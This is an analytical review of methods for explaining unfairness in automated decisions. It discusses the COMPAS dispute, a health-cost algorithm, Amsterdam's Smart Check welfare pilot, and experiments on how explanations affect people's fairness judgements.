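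In the Adult dataset, for example, AIM deletes records of women with low incomes. Deleting them reduced a neural network's equalised odds gap from 0.116 to 0.073 and its accuracy from 84.4% to 83.7%. One of the highest-scoring records was that of a 32-year-old married woman with a degree, a professional job in local government and an income below the cut-off. Three men with incomes above the cut-off accounted for most of her score of 0.996. They were similar to her in age, education and working hours, but all had larger capital gains and none worked for the government. An analyst can see these differences and judge whether the comparison is fair, which they could not do from the score alone.

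### Subpopulations paired with causes

*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and co-authors, 2025) presents ExDis, a program that looks for a subpopulation and a possible cause together. ExDis takes a table, an outcome, two groups to compare and a causal diagram. The user also divides the columns into fixed characteristics, such as ethnicity, and changeable ones, such as work experience. ExDis returns a few pairs, each with a subpopulation defined by fixed characteristics and a changeable factor whose estimated effect on the outcome differs between the two groups. It ranks the pairs by the size of that difference and limits the overlap between subpopulations.

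A subpopulation can also show the opposite of the overall pattern. In a US medical survey, 37% of men and 45% of other respondents often felt nervous. Among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had advised them to exercise, 47% of men and 43% of others did.

The researchers tested ExDis on this medical survey, a survey of software developers and US health insurance data. They compared its results with an exhaustive search for the five pairs with the highest total score. ExDis reached 100% of the best total on the medical survey, 84% on the insurance data and 55% on the developer survey. This comparison tests how well ExDis searches for high-scoring pairs, but not whether the causes it finds are real.

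In the developer survey, data and business analysts earned more than back-end developers, 106,000 dollars against 96,000. ExDis found the largest difference among white heterosexual people whose parents had attended secondary school. In this group, ExDis estimated that hoping to become a manager within five years raised an analyst's pay by 154,000 dollars and a developer's by 31,000. The estimate for analysts is hard to believe, because those in the group earned only 130,000 dollars on average. A few extreme salaries may have inflated it, or well-paid people may be more likely to expect promotion.

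ExDis limits chance findings by requiring each subpopulation to cover at least 5% of the data and each reported effect to be significant at the 5% level. The significance threshold is too weak for a search of this size. ExDis considered 184 subpopulations on average, so testing one factor with no effect in each would produce about nine false positives, and it tests many factors. ExDis also reports the difference between two effects, but two effects can each be significant without differing significantly from each other.

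### Rules for where a decision flips

In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) deliberately vary the protected attribute, as audits of language models do, and summarise the results as rules. Their tool, Remi, takes a table of people and a program that the analyst can run. It copies each person's record, changes the protected attribute in the copy, and adjusts other features where necessary, for example from "husband" to "wife". It labels each pair by whether the program makes the same decision for both, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. The branches that lead to different decisions become the rules.

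With the cut-off of 0.75 from the Shapley example, the lender's software approves only high earners from A. Changing an applicant's group changes the decision for every high earner and for no low earner, so the rule is "high income". This rule shows where the unequal treatment occurs, but treating B like A would reduce the gap only from 0.60 to 0.40, because the difference in incomes would remain.

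The researchers tested Remi on six programs whose code they could inspect. In one of them, ethnicity affects a person's college rank, and the hiring decision depends on college rank and experience. Changing ethnicity changed the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants. Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these cases. One rule covered people with about 12 to 15 years of experience and a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25. The rule is accurate, but the cause was much simpler than the 97 rules suggest: a single line of code added 5 to the college rank of some ethnic groups. Across the six programs, Remi located the known sources of discrimination in more than 83% of cases.

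Remi can also withhold the program's decision whenever a rule applies and send the case to a person. In the hiring example, this reduced discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to 2. In neural networks trained on Adult and bank-marketing data, the reduction was between 40% and 70%. A withheld decision counts as a success in these figures, although the person who takes over may also discriminate.

Chance is less of a problem here than in the other searches. If the program gives two versions of the same person different decisions, that difference is an observed fact, however many people the analyst checks. A rule can still fit the people in the table better than it fits new ones, so Akash and colleagues report what share of the cases under each rule are discriminatory and what share of all discriminatory cases the rule covers. Analysts can't compare two versions of a person in a dataset of past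 decisions by loan officers, because they can't have the officers decide again with the applicant's group changed.

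## When the explaining model is only a stand-in

An analyst who cannot run a decision system has to fit a model to its past decisions and interpret that model instead. The model may lack inputs that the system uses. It may also omit group membership, so that another feature absorbs its effect. Even a model that reproduces the system's predictions perfectly cannot show whether the system predicts the right thing. The best-known dispute in this field, over whether COMPAS is racially biased, is largely about missing inputs.

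### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's surrogate was a logistic regression, fitted to 6,172 defendants, that predicted whether a defendant's score was above "low". Its inputs included race, sex, previous offences, later arrests, the seriousness of the charge, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45).

The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477 in log-odds. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 charged with a felony, with no previous offences and no later arrest. The regression gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five previous offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, and the relative difference shrinks to 26%. For a separate COMPAS score, which predicts violent crime, ProPublica's figure was 77%.

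This test separated race only from the other columns in ProPublica's data, although Angwin and colleagues wrote in the main article that it had "isolated the effect of race". COMPAS scores come from a questionnaire and criminal records, and ProPublica noted that race is not one of the questions. The race coefficient therefore can't mean that the software uses race as an input. Either it reflects answers that ProPublica did not have, or the regression modeled one of its columns badly.

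Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, rejected the analysis. Other researchers also rejected it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

### Reconstructing part of COMPAS

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, blamed the age bands. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum but does not give the weights. Age and age at first arrest lower the score, while the scales for history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education raise it. Each scale combines several answers.

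Rudin and colleagues found a way to estimate the age term without knowing the rest. Suppose a 30-year-old was first arrested at 30 and has the best possible answers on every scale. Only age then contributes to her score, and no other 30-year-old can score lower. An analyst can therefore estimate what age contributes from the lowest score at each age, even without seeing most of the answers.

If the guide's formula were right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. They lie on a curve, which Rudin and colleagues approximated with straight pieces, using about 100 people for each score:

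| Score | Age | Change in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent reoffending | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
| | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| | Over 48 | −0.026 |

(The raw score is the number that the software later converts to the scale from 1 to 10.)

Three age bands follow this curve badly. A 26-year-old's general score is 0.78 higher than that of a 44-year-old with the same answers, but ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age. Black defendants in the data are also younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. If they are younger within each band too, the regression will attribute some of the effect of youth to race. (Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint made its own mistake about ProPublica's model, describing the age term as a straight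 line. The published paper corrects this.)

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each defendant's score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model, and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are known.

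That conclusion is too strong, because even a sizeable effect may reduce the error only a little. About half of the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black, so a difference of about 0.2 between Black defendants and everyone else would reduce the error from 0.573 to 0.562. For someone under 33, being four years younger makes as large a difference. The difference between Black defendants and everyone else may come entirely from missing answers about work and education, but the reconstruction does not show that it is negligible.

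### Missing answers

Rudin and colleagues also object to earlier surrogates of COMPAS, including Tan and colleagues' mimic model, because those surrogates used only ProPublica's columns. Suppose COMPAS gives unemployed defendants higher scores, and young defendants are more often unemployed. A surrogate with a column for age but none for employment will attribute some of the effect of unemployment to age.

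Critics often say that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, issued under Northpointe's current trading name, most of the 137 serve to assess defendants' needs, and the risk assessment has only six inputs. In a reply to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score draws on at most 26 of the questions. The two counts may be compatible, since each scale combines several questions. Even on the lower count, public records cover only part of what COMPAS uses:

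| Scale | Used in | Questions that public records can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General score | 4 of 4 |
| History of violence | Violence score | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence score | 3 of 5 |
| Work and education | Both scores | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General score | 0 of 10 |

The gaps in this table are also a problem for the reconstruction. At most ages, it needs at least one person with the best possible answers on every scale, and nobody outside the company can check this for work, education or substance abuse. Perhaps no 19-year-old in the data has the best possible answers about work and education, because few people of that age have held a steady job. The lowest score at 19 would then include a penalty for employment history, and part of the steep drop before 22 would not be due to age. The method also assumes that the score is the sum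 of its terms and that no answer on a scale lowers it. Rudin and colleagues accept that they cannot verify their hypotheses without the company's formula.

Northpointe replied that its guide gave an "informal" description and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the software does use a curve for age, but the reply does not confirm it. The company also pointed out that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is the same as current age for anyone arrested for the first time.

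A feature can look unimportant in a surrogate because the analyst measured it differently from the system. The article had counted previous charges and found that COMPAS depended only weakly on criminal history. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, and when Rudin and colleagues recounted using arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship.

### What survives of ProPublica's findings

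ProPublica calculated its error rates by counting how many defendants with each score were arrested again, so the rates do not depend on its regression. Removing the 998 surplus reoffenders that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found in the two-year file lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the false negative rate. It cannot change the false positive rate, which covers only people with no new arrest, so Black defendants' false positive rate remains 21 percentage points higher than white defendants'.

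What the difference means is less clear. Among defendants who scored above "low", police arrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants again, so a higher score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Northpointe defended COMPAS with measures of this kind. The two sides' measures are linked by a formula. Let $p$ be the share of a group with a new arrest, $PPV$ the share of its higher-scoring members with a new arrest, and $FNR$ its false negative rate. The false positive rate is then

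$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

In ProPublica's file, $p$ is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if $PPV$ and $FNR$ were the same for both groups, the Black false positive rate would be 1.6 times the white one. It was actually 1.9 times as high. (The surplus reoffenders affect both values of $p$.)

A model that doesn't use race can also produce a racial gap in error rates. In the preprint, Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are about half the size of COMPAS's. They report that a simple model that also uses previous offences has gaps as large as COMPAS's.

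They also call the comparison of error rates invalid. They argue that because ProPublica included age and criminal history in its regression, it must have thought that a score depending only on those two would be fair. But an analyst can include age to see how much of a gap it accounts for without approving of its use. The difference in error rates is real whatever its cause, but ProPublica did not establish that race had an effect beyond those of age and criminal history.

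Some later work errs in the opposite direction. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites the reconstruction for its claim that follow-up research showed the bias was "likely a property of the data generation process". The reconstruction cannot show that, because it rests on untestable assumptions.

### When income stands in for group

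In ProPublica's regression, race may have absorbed the effect of missing answers. Other features can similarly absorb the effect of the protected attribute if an analyst leaves it out.

Suppose she models the lender's approvals using income alone. The model fits the lender's overall approval rates, 0.775 for high earners and 0.267 for low earners, so a high income appears to add 0.508. The true effect is smaller in both groups, at 0.4 in A and 0.5 in B.

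The additive regression with both features shows where the excess comes from. There, a high income adds 0.44 and membership of B subtracts 0.164. Members of B make up 25% of high earners and 67% of low earners. Comparing high earners with low earners therefore also compares a set of people with few members of B to a set with many:

$$0.508 = 0.44 + (-0.164)\times(0.25-0.667)$$

The last term, 0.068, is really part of the penalty for belonging to B. It would be zero if the two groups had equal shares of high earners. If B had the larger share, the term would be negative and income would look less important than it is.

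The income-only model uses the same approval rates as Neumark's pooled reference, so its predictions differ by 0.203 between the groups, all attributed to income. The decomposition reports the other 0.137 of the lender's gap as unexplained, but this model omits it entirely. An analyst could correctly report that the model does not use group while the loan officers continued to reject applicants from B.

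If the lender replaced its officers with this model, the explanation would become accurate, because the model would add 0.508 for a high income. But 0.068 of that weight would come from the officers' treatment of B, much as marital status took over part of the role of sex in Begley and colleagues' retrained network.

### Equally good models that disagree

The income-only model fits almost as well as a model with both income and group. If each model approves everyone whose predicted probability is at least 0.5, both approve all the high earners and nobody else, and both match the lender's decision for 150 of the 200 applicants. If the analyst instead compares the predicted probabilities with the decisions, adding group reduces the typical error only from 0.433 to 0.425. Yet only the model with group contains penalties for belonging to B, of 0.1 and 0.2.

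When Rudin and colleagues added race to their models of the general COMPAS score, the error fell by 1.7% to 2.9%. They treated this small improvement as evidence that race matters little, but the improvement is similar in the loan table, where a penalty accounts for about half the gap.

An analyst can report a range of models instead of choosing one. In a separate study that Rudin and colleagues describe, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici consider all models that approximate COMPAS well and look for those that depend most and least on race. If even the model that depends least on race relied on it heavily, the case that race affects COMPAS scores would be much stronger. If some good models ignored race, accuracy could not show whether it has an effect. The range still covers only models built from the columns the analyst has, so it would not account for the missing answers about work.

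Explanations can also be made to look fairer than the system they describe, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### When the label stands in for what matters

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score from one widely used algorithm. The software automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients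 had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the disparity were removed, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those receiving extra help instead of 17.7%.

The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick minority patients, so they run up higher costs. Another study of the same case, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, notes that the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients.

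Unfairness can be hard to see when predictions are accurate. Suppose treating each chronic condition costs 2,000 dollars a year for a white patient and 1,500 for a Black patient, because the Black patient sees a doctor less often. If each patient's spending stays the same every year, software that predicts next year's cost from this year's is right for everyone. But if a programme admits patients with a predicted cost of at least 6,000 dollars, a white patient needs three conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs four.

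An analyst who fits a readable model to these costs will find that past spending predicts them perfectly, leaving nothing for race to explain. Past costs were also among the real algorithm's inputs, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. If the analyst replaced past spending with race and the number of conditions, the model would show that each condition adds 500 dollars less for Black patients. But she could not tell from a model of cost whether those patients were missing out on care or needed less of it because their illnesses were milder. If they needed less care, their lower scores would be correct.

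No feature-level model trained on cost can settle this, because the fault lies in the relation between cost and need, and the model has no measure of need. The analyst has to compare the scores with a separate measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would also have missed the fault, since cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

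The remedy was to predict a different target. In a simulation, a target based on health reduced the bias by 84%, according to Healthcare Dive. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares possible labels on a small sample to try to catch such problems earlier. It tests total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels for 1,024 patients, balanced by race. This works only if someone has recorded a better label. Even a count of chronic conditions may be too low for people who rarely see a doctor, because doctors haven't diagnosed all their conditions.

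### Checking a surrogate

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its predictions match those of the system it imitates. Analysts should measure it separately for each group. The income-only model's average prediction over all applicants is 0.47, the same as the lender's overall approval rate. But its average is 0.068 too low for group A and 0.068 too high for group B, so it predicts a gap of 0.203 between the groups, when the real gap is 0.34.

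A surrogate can have good fidelity in every group and still use the wrong features. In the earlier postcode example, a surrogate that uses income and group can match all four approval rates although the lender's software uses income and postcode. If everyone in A lives in the north of the city and everyone in B in the south, testing the surrogate on more applicants like the original 200 would never reveal the mistake. The analyst can find it only with held-out inputs that include combinations the original data lack, such as a high earner from B who lives in the north. For that applicant, the surrogate would predict an approval rate of 0.7, and the software would give 0.8.

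If no such applicants exist, she has to invent them, which requires access to the real model. Northpointe says that every agency using its instruments can see all the variables and the scoring process, but Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored cannot see them. Since the *Loomis* case, Wisconsin courts must be warned that the company treats how it weights the factors as a trade secret.

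Seeing a model's inputs without its formula is of limited use. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake in his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score. The researchers also suspected a data error in the case of a person who had 22 arrests and the lowest possible violence score, but they could not confirm it without the formula.

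In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) want public bodies to secure access when they buy a system, through contracts that guarantee documentation, change logs and independent testing. Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations fitted after the fact can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. That is a good reason to distrust a certificate based on a surrogate, but an auditor can still prove unfairness in a particular case, for example by finding two applicants who differ only in group and receive different decisions.

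Another option is to make the decisions with a readable model, which needs no surrogate. Wang, Han and colleagues compared models on 12 prediction problems, using criminal records from Florida and Kentucky. The black-box models did not do significantly better than the readable ones, and several readable models were more accurate than COMPAS. The models did not transfer well between the two states, so each place would need its own model.

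Rudin and colleagues give a short example of such a model, which predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. They do not recommend this rule, but anyone can see that it treats young men and young women differently and object to it.

Access to a model does not show whether its label measures the right thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore also want auditors to name the proxies behind a system's target and explain why they represent the underlying goal. An auditor with the health algorithm's complete code could have worked out exactly how it predicted cost, but would still have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

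## What happened when people acted on explanations or corrections

Researchers have tested most methods in this field on public datasets, where the results don't affect anyone's loan or benefits. Amsterdam tried a readable model and a bias correction on people applying for welfare, but stopped after a pilot in which the bias seemed to change direction.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing software called Smart Check to do this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. The main technical account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare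 fraud algorithm*, by investigative journalists who obtained the code and had the city run their tests on applicants' data.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model built as a sum of readable curves. Its 15 features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city left out sex, nationality and other protected attributes and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged every application it scored above 0.56.

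The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect migrants, the model could have learned the same bias. The data also differed from the city's ordinary caseload. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

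The city tested the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
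| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows favour the Dutch applicants and the last favours the non-Dutch. The second and third rows together imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "worthy", so part of the 18-point gap in flags was already in the labels. The figures cannot show whether non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes or staff judged them more harshly.

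The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. This measure also made the gap look smaller. The gap was 4 points in the second row and 18 in the third, which counts only people who should have been left alone.

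### The correction and the pilot

The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labeled "worthy" of investigation, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases labeled not worth investigating.

The lender could similarly weight its records, counting each approval as 0.73 of a record in group A and 1.57 in group B, and each rejection as 1.47 in A and 0.76 in B. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 0.47. But suppose the lender's model, like Smart Check, cannot use group membership, and income is its only feature. The weights can only change how much the model relies on the features it has, and A still has more high earners, so training on the weighted records reduces the predicted gap only from 0.20 to 0.17.

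The correction worked better in Amsterdam, where Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same share of wrong flags. But the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. As with COMPAS, an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure at once, but a more accurate one can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it presents such trade-offs as unavoidable.

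Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave unfairness in combinations of groups, such as migrant women. A council of welfare recipients and advocates wanted the city to drop the project. The city went ahead with a pilot in mid-2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The first model had been biased against non-Dutch applicants and men. The pilot also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The alderman in charge ended the project in November 2023, after it had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for consultants.

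After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the bias remained. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

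### What a readable model contributed

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) lists transparency and understandability among the city's safeguards against harmful algorithms. Smart Check made outside scrutiny easier. The journalists could enter an invented applicant and see how the model scored that applicant. The council of recipients persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, although it needed only a list of the features to do so, not the curves.

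Neither journalistic account describes anyone using the curves to look for the source of the bias. City staff may have done so internally, but the correction did not require it, since reweighting needs only each person's nationality and label.

An analyst could easily have compared each feature's average contribution to the score for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as in the SHAP simulation. If most of the gap had come from the number of addresses on file, the city could then have asked whether frequent moves lead to errors in applications, or whether migrants move more often and caseworkers find that suspicious. The city could not have answered that question from the model's curves, because the model learned them from the caseworkers' labels.

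They would not have explained the reversal either. If the city used the same reweighted model in the pilot as in the last test, the curves were the same too, so something else must have changed. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The applicants.** People who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, for example in their assets or previous benefits.
- **The verdicts.** A flag counted as wrong if staff found the application not worth investigating. The pilot's pattern resembles the one the city had found among caseworkers, so human judgement may have contributed to both.
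- **Chance.** Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be too large to put down to chance so easily.

Comparing each feature's contribution in the two periods would help test the first possibility. Testing the second would need a fresh review of the same applications by people who did not know the applicants' sex or nationality. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not obviously the change in direction. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier data when it reran the tests. The reversal therefore remains unexplained, and there is no evidence from this case that a closer look at the curves would have saved the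 project.

### Seven claims about explanations

Amsterdam was not alone in hoping that a readable model would be a fairer one. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected statements about explanations and fairness from 175 articles. They sorted the statements into seven claims and set out objections to each. In shortened form:

| Claim about explanations | An objection |
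|---|---|
| They help to achieve fairness in general | People can understand a system perfectly and still find it unfair |
| They let people report whether a model is fair | A model that ignores race or sex can still produce unequal outcomes |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The analyst must first assume a definition of fairness, and often a causal diagram |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Suppressing a protected attribute can make predictions worse for a disadvantaged group |
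| They help people judge fairness | Companies can choose explanations that mislead |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Common explanations do not show which decisions to override |

The third claim applies to most methods for explaining a gap. Deck and colleagues' examples include Begley and colleagues' Shapley values and Zhang and Bareinboim's causal effects. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't invalidate these methods. An analyst who divides up a demographic parity difference has chosen that measure and can say so, and the calculation still shows which features produce the difference.

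Deck and colleagues' objection to the sixth claim is more damaging. If explanations make everyone feel better about a system, people harmed by it are less likely to complain. They cite one study in which explanations raised ratings of fairness even though the researchers had described the model as unfair. They want explanations to raise confidence in fair systems and lower it in unfair ones. They also cite an experiment showing that companies have an incentive to pick whichever type of explanation is least likely to expose a problem.

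The survey covers articles published up to September 2022 and classifies arguments rather than measuring effects. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) takes a similar view. It accepts that explanations can in principle reveal direct discrimination, but says they cannot address matters such as power, how the problem is framed and who is assigned responsibility.

### Which explanations expose which problems

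Experiments can test some of these claims by showing people an unfair model, with and without an explanation. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared four styles of explanation. For the loan example, they might look like this:

| Style | What a rejected high earner from B would learn |
|---|---|
| Influence | A high income counts strongly in favour, and belonging to B counts against |
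| Demographic | The lender rejected 70% of past applicants from B and 22.5% of past high earners |
| Sensitivity | The lender would have approved you if you had belonged to A |
| Case-based | The lender rejected 30% of past applicants with your income and group |

The first two styles are global, meaning they describe the model or the data as a whole, while the other two are local, meaning they concern one decision.

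Dodge and colleagues trained two versions of a logistic regression to predict reoffending, one on COMPAS data and one on the same data processed to reduce racial bias. The processing lowered the coefficient for African American defendants from 0.177 to −0.036. Each of 160 online workers in the US saw one version of the model and one style of explanation, read six cases, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the software's method was. The researchers chose two of the six cases because changing the defendant's race would have changed the original model's prediction.

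The workers rated the original model as less fair than the corrected one, and gave lower ratings to the two cases in which race had been decisive. The gap between those two cases and the others was larger with local explanations. The clearest contrast was between the sensitivity and influence styles (p = 0.02), while two other comparisons between local and global styles were weaker (p = 0.07). This makes sense because a sensitivity explanation shows whether race mattered for a particular defendant, which a statement like "race counts a little" does not.

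The researchers also expected sensitivity explanations to stand out most with the original model. Their first analysis did not support this (p = 0.66), but the effect became significant (p = 0.03) once they accounted for whether each worker objected to using race at all. A third of the workers did not object, and they rated the original model no lower than the corrected one. The result is plausible, but the researchers reached it after trying and dropping several other terms, so it needs to be replicated with an analysis plan fixed in advance.

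The model's confidence was lowest in the cases where race was decisive, averaging 52%. A worker who saw that outcomes for similar defendants were split almost evenly may have called the prediction unfair because it looked like a guess. This reaction is hard to separate from a concern about race, particularly for case-based explanations.

### When explanations spread the bias

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) measured whether people noticed unfairness and whether they then decided differently. They took real loans from the lending website Prosper and added an invented gender to each borrower. They made late repayment more common among women, so that a model trained on the data would be biased against them. Some participants saw each borrower's gender. Others saw the borrower's university instead, which was a proxy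 for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

The analysis covers 350 online participants. Each judged ten applicants with the help of the model's predictions, which favoured 60% of the men and 40% of the women. About 60% of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. These are the effects of adding the chart:

| Effect of the chart | Gender shown | University shown |
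|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women's acceptance rate | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People noticed that the model was unfair when the chart showed a bar for gender, but not when the same bias operated through universities. In both cases, they accepted fewer women than people who had seen no chart did. The chart gave some participants a reason to agree with the model. After seeing a negative bar for a women's college, they wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

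Goyal and colleagues next told everyone that the model had favoured men, and told some of the university group which colleges women attended. They then showed participants ten more applicants. Among people who had the chart and received both pieces of information, the ratio of women's to men's acceptances rose by 0.16. Without the chart, it rose by 0.06, which was not significant. So the information seems to help most when people can also see where the bias enters a particular prediction.

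People who had the chart and both pieces of information made decisions only 0.03 fairer on this ratio than people who had neither the chart nor the information, and the difference was not significant. The information had roughly undone the harm that the chart caused. It did not sway some participants, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The chart also made decisions more accurate, by 4 percentage points when gender was shown and by 2 points when university was shown. But the researchers had built the bias against women into the repayment outcomes, so decisions that followed the model's bias counted as accurate.

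These results do not transfer directly to an analyst looking for the source of a gap. Goyal and colleagues' participants judged applicants one at a time and heard nothing about fairness until after the first ten. An analyst would start with the gap and could check how many applicants from each university were women. The experiment more closely resembles the work of a loan officer who receives a score with a chart beside it, and it is a serious warning about that use. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on rental housing, in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the researchers removed the model.

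### Parole decisions with a warning about bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a much more hopeful result. They asked 48 lay people in the US, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on COMPAS records. The candidates' criminal histories were the same across races and sexes. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and how much each feature contributed to it.

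Neither the AI nor its bias was real. The recommendations were right exactly half the time by design, and a random number generator produced the charts. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a warning about bias. It cannot show whether an accurate account of a model's bias works better than an invented one.

Daish and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between each participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates. They ignored the direction of the gap and averaged its size over all participants. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points when people decided alone to 14 with the bias charts, and the gap between men and women fell from 23 to 12. Both changes were statistically significant.

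The number of decisions also changed, however, and this alone could produce the result. A person who decides by tossing a coin will rarely deny parole to exactly the same number of Black and white candidates. With only four of each, the difference will often be large. If someone makes $n$ decisions, half of them about each race, the average size of the gap from coin tosses is

$$\binom{n}{n/2}\Big/2^n$$

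The results for race are almost exactly what this formula predicts:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Racial gap reported (points) | Gap expected from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

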